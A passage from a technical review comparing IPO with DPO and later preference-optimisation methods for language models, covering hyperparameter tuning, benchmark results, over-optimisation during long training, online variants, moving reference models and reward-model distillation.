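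Whether a method was pairwise or pointwise made more difference. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning their losses depend only on the difference between the scores of the two responses. The other four methods are pointwise and push each score up or down separately. With the 8B model, the pairwise methods averaged 5.1 points more on AlpacaEval 2, and each beat every pointwise method. Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise methods use part of the model's capacity to change the average score for each prompt, which doesn't help rank the responses. A toy experiment with very small neural networks supported this explanation. The pairwise losses did better when the network was just too small to do both, and the advantage vanished in larger networks.

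A separate SFT stage mattered even more for ORPO, which normally combines SFT and preference training in one step. Splitting the two raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8% to 24.1%. But SFT on a tenth of the UltraChat data was enough to reach at least 95% of the final score.

### A weak method or a badly tuned one?

The evidence that IPO is simply weaker on chat comes mainly from the SimPO results. IPO lost to DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with two model families, each in a Base and an Instruct version. The researchers who did the tuning had no evident reason to favour DPO, since DPO and IPO were both rivals to their own method. The comparison by Saeidi and colleagues adds little, because they fixed β at a value that may have been very bad for IPO.

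The best evidence that IPO's low scores in the SimPO study reflected poor tuning, not a weak method, comes from comparing them with the results of Gorbatovski and colleagues. Both groups trained Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback, and both tested it on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO scored 21.5% in the first study and 23.1% in the second, so the two set-ups seem comparable, but IPO rose from 11.8% to 24.5%. IPO also overtook SimPO with the 8B Llama models, where IPO gained 13.8 points between the studies, DPO 8.6 and SimPO 5.7, although the second group used a newer version of Llama.

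This makes poor settings the more likely explanation for IPO's low scores in 2024. DPO's gain suggests that Meng and colleagues had not found its best settings either. It is less clear what went wrong with IPO. If they summed the log-probabilities, a search that stopped at a β of 0.01, as Hugging Face's did, would have missed the best value, 0.001, by a factor of ten. If they averaged them, a β of about 0.2 would have set roughly the same target for a 200-token response as 0.001 does with summing, and an ordinary search could easily have come near it. In that case, the averaging itself or the learning rate may have been at fault. Rerunning IPO in the four SimPO settings with summed log-probabilities and a β of 0.001 would largely settle the question.

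With tuning, IPO matches DPO on these benchmarks, but the results give little support to the original argument for IPO. It reached its best chat scores with a target so large that it restrained the model little more than DPO did. Chat benchmarks also don't score how close a model stays to the reference model.

The best β also seems to depend on the length of training and the learning rate. In the IPO paper's notation, Tang and colleagues found IPO's best β for summaries to be about 0.5, while Gorbatovski and colleagues, using preference data from the same source, found 0.005. Tang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, while Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for about 570, with learning rates at least ten times lower. In such a short run, the gap has little time to overshoot its target, and the small target set by a high β mostly just stops the model from learning.

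## Long training, and later methods that changed IPO's data, reference model or target

IPO's finite target can only restrain a model that trains long enough to reach it. Most of the comparisons that ranked IPO against DPO on chat stopped after one pass through the data, so they barely tested the overfitting that the IPO paper predicted. Studies that track quality during training test it better, and in them IPO can also deteriorate, but usually later than DPO. Later methods kept IPO's squared loss and changed the training responses, the reference model or the target.

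### Quality as the model drifts

Over-optimisation occurs when a model's real quality falls while training continues to improve the training objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it in RLHF, where the model learns to exploit errors in the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in DPO, IPO and SLiC, which have no separate reward model. Two of the eight researchers on the second paper, Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, had also co-written the DPO paper.

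They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, both at the end of the single epoch and at four points along the way. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. It roughly followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF:

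$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here a and b are fitted constants, and quality peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Most of the loosely constrained 6.9B runs peaked in the first quarter of the epoch and then got worse, so stopping after one epoch, as most practitioners do, does not reliably prevent over-optimisation.

IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO and SLiC, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or none. The 1B model over-optimised almost immediately with every loss. IPO also ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β, partly because β is scaled differently in the two losses, so a given value holds IPO closer to the reference model than it holds DPO. Some IPO runs may have avoided over-optimisation only because they stayed so close to the reference model. Each setting was run only once, and the check on a second model and dataset covered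 DPO and SLiC but not IPO.

The training statistics did not predict the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor a model's accuracy in ranking the paired responses predicted its win rate, whether it was trained with IPO or one of the other losses.

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained a 7B model and Cohere's 35B Command R for up to one epoch. They tried six values of β for each method and used summed log-probabilities for DPO and IPO. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other chat models. On UltraFeedback, the 7B runs with very large gaps between chosen and rejected responses lost quality after about 1,000 steps, roughly half an epoch, under both IPO and DPO. A low β makes IPO's target so large that the model can deteriorate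 before reaching it.

The signal is the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when their probabilities are nearly equal. At first, training lowers the probability of the tokens in the chosen responses until other tokens are about as likely, so entropy rises. Later the chosen tokens become less likely than the others, and entropy falls. With DPO and IPO, this turning point often coincided with the peak in quality, so Shi and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to stop training.

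The chosen responses can become less likely because both losses depend only on the gap between two responses, and many different models can have the same gap. IPO's finite target limits the gap but doesn't determine how much probability goes to other responses. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to a chosen response, a rejected one and a third that never appears in the data. An IPO target of 5 is met when the chosen response is 148 times as likely as the rejected one. A model that gives them 99.3% and 0.7% meets the target, but so does one that gives them 0.148% and 0.001% and puts the remaining 99.85% on the unseen response. Rafailov and colleagues saw this kind of shift in a toy problem with a single preference pair, where IPO, like DPO and SLiC, moved much of the probability to sequences outside the data.

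### Twenty thousand steps on Reddit summaries

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), at Google, trained for much longer. They started from a T5 model with 770 million parameters that had already been trained on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and trained it for 20,000 steps of 32 pairs each. That is about seven passes through the usual training set for this task, which has 92,820 comparisons. At regular intervals, they used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the model's summaries with those of the starting model.

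DPO and IPO improved at a similar rate at first. DPO's score peaked around step 2,000 and then collapsed. IPO's score peaked at about the same time but stayed near that level to the end. A one-epoch run would have stopped near step 2,900, before the worst of DPO's collapse at around step 5,000.

The probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell throughout. With IPO the fall was mild. With DPO it was steep, and steeper for the rejected responses, so the gap kept growing. The researchers also ran each loss without the reference model, which made little difference to these figures:

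| Loss | Reference model | Final log-ratio gap | Curvature at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO's logistic loss | Yes | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| DPO's logistic loss | No | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| IPO's squared loss | Yes | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| IPO's squared loss | No | 4.9 | 2.0 |

Dropping the reference model did make the summaries slightly but consistently worse with the squared loss.

Curvature is the second derivative of the loss, here with respect to βh, and measures how quickly the slope changes. IPO's squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere. DPO's curvature starts at 0.25 and shrinks as the gap grows. At a gap of 73 with β = 0.1, it is nearly 400 times smaller than its starting value.

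Agarwal and colleagues use curvature to bound the distance between the trained model and an ideal one, whose gap h* minimises the expected loss on every pair. If training brings the average loss to within ε of the ideal model's and the curvature is at least c, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta h - \beta h^*)^2\big] \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{c}$$

Where the loss is flat, models with very different gaps have almost the same loss, so a low loss is weak evidence that the gap is close to the ideal. With ε = 0.01, the typical error in βh is at most 0.1 when c is 2, but it can be as large as 5.5 when c is 0.00066. This comparison is rough because an ε of 0.01 doesn't mean quite the same thing for both losses. A second step extends the bound from the responses in the data to those the ideal model would write, but only if the data cover such responses well enough. The final bound on the KL divergence between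 the two models also loosens as c shrinks.

A loose bound allows for a bad model but doesn't prove that training will produce one. The proof also assumes that the trained model can match the ideal one. The researchers concede that the squared loss models preferences less realistically than Bradley-Terry, because it assumes the chance of winning rises linearly with the difference in reward.

The experiment supports the prediction in the IPO paper more directly than any chat benchmark, but it covers only one small model, one task and three values of β (0.1, 0.5 and 1). DPO did best at the lowest value, 0.1. IPO did about equally well at all three, which set targets of 10, 2 and 1 in this version of the loss, so its stability didn't depend on a very tight target. However, DPO did best with a β of about 10 in the equally long runs by Tang and colleagues, and a value that high might have delayed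 or prevented the collapse in this experiment.

Two other details may have hurt DPO's results. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps and then stayed constant, so DPO's decline began just as the rate reached its maximum. The prompt for Gemini described a rater who "prefers very short and high quality summaries", and models trained with DPO tend to write longer responses as training goes on. But length alone is unlikely to explain the collapse, given how far the probabilities of the human-rated summaries had fallen. All runs included a small extra penalty on KL divergence, which evidently didn't prevent DPO's decline.

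### Fresh responses: online IPO and IPO-MD

Calandriello and colleagues changed the data IPO trains on. In their online version, the model being trained writes two new responses to each prompt, and a separate preference model estimates the probability p that the first is better. The loss counts the pair in both orders, weighted by p and 1 − p, which changes the target for the gap to (2p − 1)/(2β). The target is zero when the two responses are equally good, and 80% of its usual value when p is 0.9. The squared penalty now applies to responses the model currently writes, which are the ones that determine its KL divergence from the reference model.

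IPO-MD is a variant of IPO that generates responses by combining the current model's and the reference model's scores for each next token. The reference model had a weight of 12.5% in the best run.

The "MD" comes from Nash-MD, which treats alignment as a game in which two models compete to write the preferred response while staying near the reference model. When the current model writes both responses, online IPO has the same average update as a model playing this game against itself. With blended responses, the updates of IPO-MD and Nash-MD differ, but both methods reach the same solution.

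The experiment again used a 770-million-parameter T5 model trained on Reddit summaries, but the new prompts were news articles. Calandriello and colleagues tried five values of β from 0.1 to 10, trained for up to 30,000 steps, and picked the best checkpoint for each method. They repeated the best settings with three random seeds. PaLM 2, acting as judge, preferred online IPO to online DPO 60.8% of the time and IPO-MD to online DPO 60.0%, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.8 points. Online IPO and IPO-MD performed too similarly to distinguish, so IPO-MD's blending brought no measurable benefit.

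This is a clearer win for IPO than most. The search covered values above and below each method's best β, which was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO. The comparison also used each method's best checkpoint, so IPO's lead did not depend on DPO collapsing late in training. But the result comes from one task and a small model, and it covers only the online versions of the two methods.

Online training also clearly improved on the ordinary versions of both IPO and DPO. The researchers note that their set-up greatly favours online methods, because the starting model can already write good summaries. Online training also needs a preference model, which here had 3 billion parameters, about four times as many as the model it helped to train. Direct alignment methods became popular largely because they don't need a second model of this kind.

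### A reference model that moves

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) changed the reference model instead. The same T-Tech team later found IPO level with DPO in a much larger comparison. Their trust-region methods update the reference model during training. A soft update moves the reference model's parameters part of the way towards the trained model's at every step, while a hard update replaces the reference model with a copy of the trained model after a fixed number of steps.

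The researchers updated the reference model because DPO's loss flattens as the gap grows. They suspect that the vanishing curvature makes it hard to reverse a fall in the probability of the chosen responses. Updating the reference model brings the gap back towards zero, where the loss is curved again. They suggest that something similar may happen with IPO, but this is less obvious because IPO's squared loss is equally curved at every gap.

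For the chat benchmarks, they trained Llama 3 8B with either soft updates, which moved the reference model 80% of the way to the current policy at each step, or hard updates, which replaced it with the current policy every 32 steps.

| Setting and benchmark | DPO | DPO, soft / hard updates | IPO | IPO, soft / hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) | 18.2% | 27.3% / 27.7% | 14.4% | 29.5% / 28.1% |
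| Base, Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 21.3% / 20.2% | 17.8% | 19.4% / 21.1% |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) | 40.3% | 43.5% / 42.8% | 35.6% | 43.6% / 42.6% |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 34.7% / 32.4% | 30.5% | 33.8% / 34.5% |

With a moving reference model, IPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 roughly doubled in the Base setting. But Gorbatovski and colleagues took the scores for plain DPO and IPO from the SimPO study by Meng and colleagues, where IPO was probably badly tuned. Plain IPO reached 28.2% in the T-Tech team's later comparison, though with a slightly newer Llama model. Much of the apparent gain from moving the reference model may therefore come from better settings.

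The team did train its own plain IPO models for two smaller tasks, using Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The gains were less consistent there. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred IPO with hard updates every 512 steps to plain IPO by 52.5% to 38.2% at 6.9B and by 47.4% to 38.2% at 12B, but only by 45.8% to 44.6% at 2.8B. Soft updates did worse than plain IPO at all three sizes. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues, both kinds of update clearly beat plain IPO at 2.8B but made little difference at 12B.

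Updating the reference model also changes what IPO's target means, in effect removing the fixed limit that set IPO apart. Each hard update resets the gap to zero, so after ten updates the gap measured from the original model can be ten times the target. With a soft update of 80% per step, the gap stays near zero, where the DPO and IPO losses both push it wider. This may be why the two methods score so similarly with soft updates.

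Giving up that limit did not make over-optimisation worse. Using the 2.8B model on the dialogues, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied β and compared GPT-4's quality scores at equal KL divergence from the original SFT model. Plain IPO's scores began to fall at a lower divergence, while the trust-region version's kept improving and reached a higher peak. If this holds more widely, distance from the starting model is not harmful in itself, and a fixed reference model is a crude way to prevent over-optimisation.

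### A separate target for each pair

The remaining part to change is the target itself, which in IPO is the same for every pair. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, replace the constant with the difference between two scores from a reward model:

$$L_{\rm distill} = \big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta h\big)^2$$

Here h is the log-ratio gap between y₁ and y₂. If the reward is 1 for every chosen response and 0 for every rejected one, the loss is IPO's with a target of 1/β. With a real reward model, the target is larger for pairs that differ more in quality. The target is always finite, which avoids DPO's infinite gaps. Once the reward model exists, the pairs need no human labels. If the reward model is correct and the data cover every possible response, the model that minimizes this loss also maximizes the RLHF objective.

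Because IPO's target is constant, adding evidence that one response is better than another can shrink the gap between them. Suppose the data show that A beats B and B beats C. IPO can meet a target of t for both pairs by placing A and C 2t apart. If the data also show that A beats C, IPO's loss also pulls that gap toward t, and the best compromise places A and C only about 1.33t apart. Targets based on differences between reward scores don't conflict in this way, because the difference between A and C equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

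The method depends on the quality of the reward model, so Fisch and colleagues also propose a cautious version that uses several reward models. It trains the language model to do well even under the least favourable of them, and adds a KL penalty to keep the language model near the reference model.

They tested the methods on Reddit summaries with training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. A separate reward model supplied the preference labels and scored the results. They tried seven values of β each for DPO and IPO. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods did better than both DPO and IPO, and the version with several reward models generally did best. When the longer summary usually won, distilling from a single reward model did best. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where they introduced no such bias and did not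 test IPO, the gain over DPO was small. The version with several reward models beat the SFT model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO.
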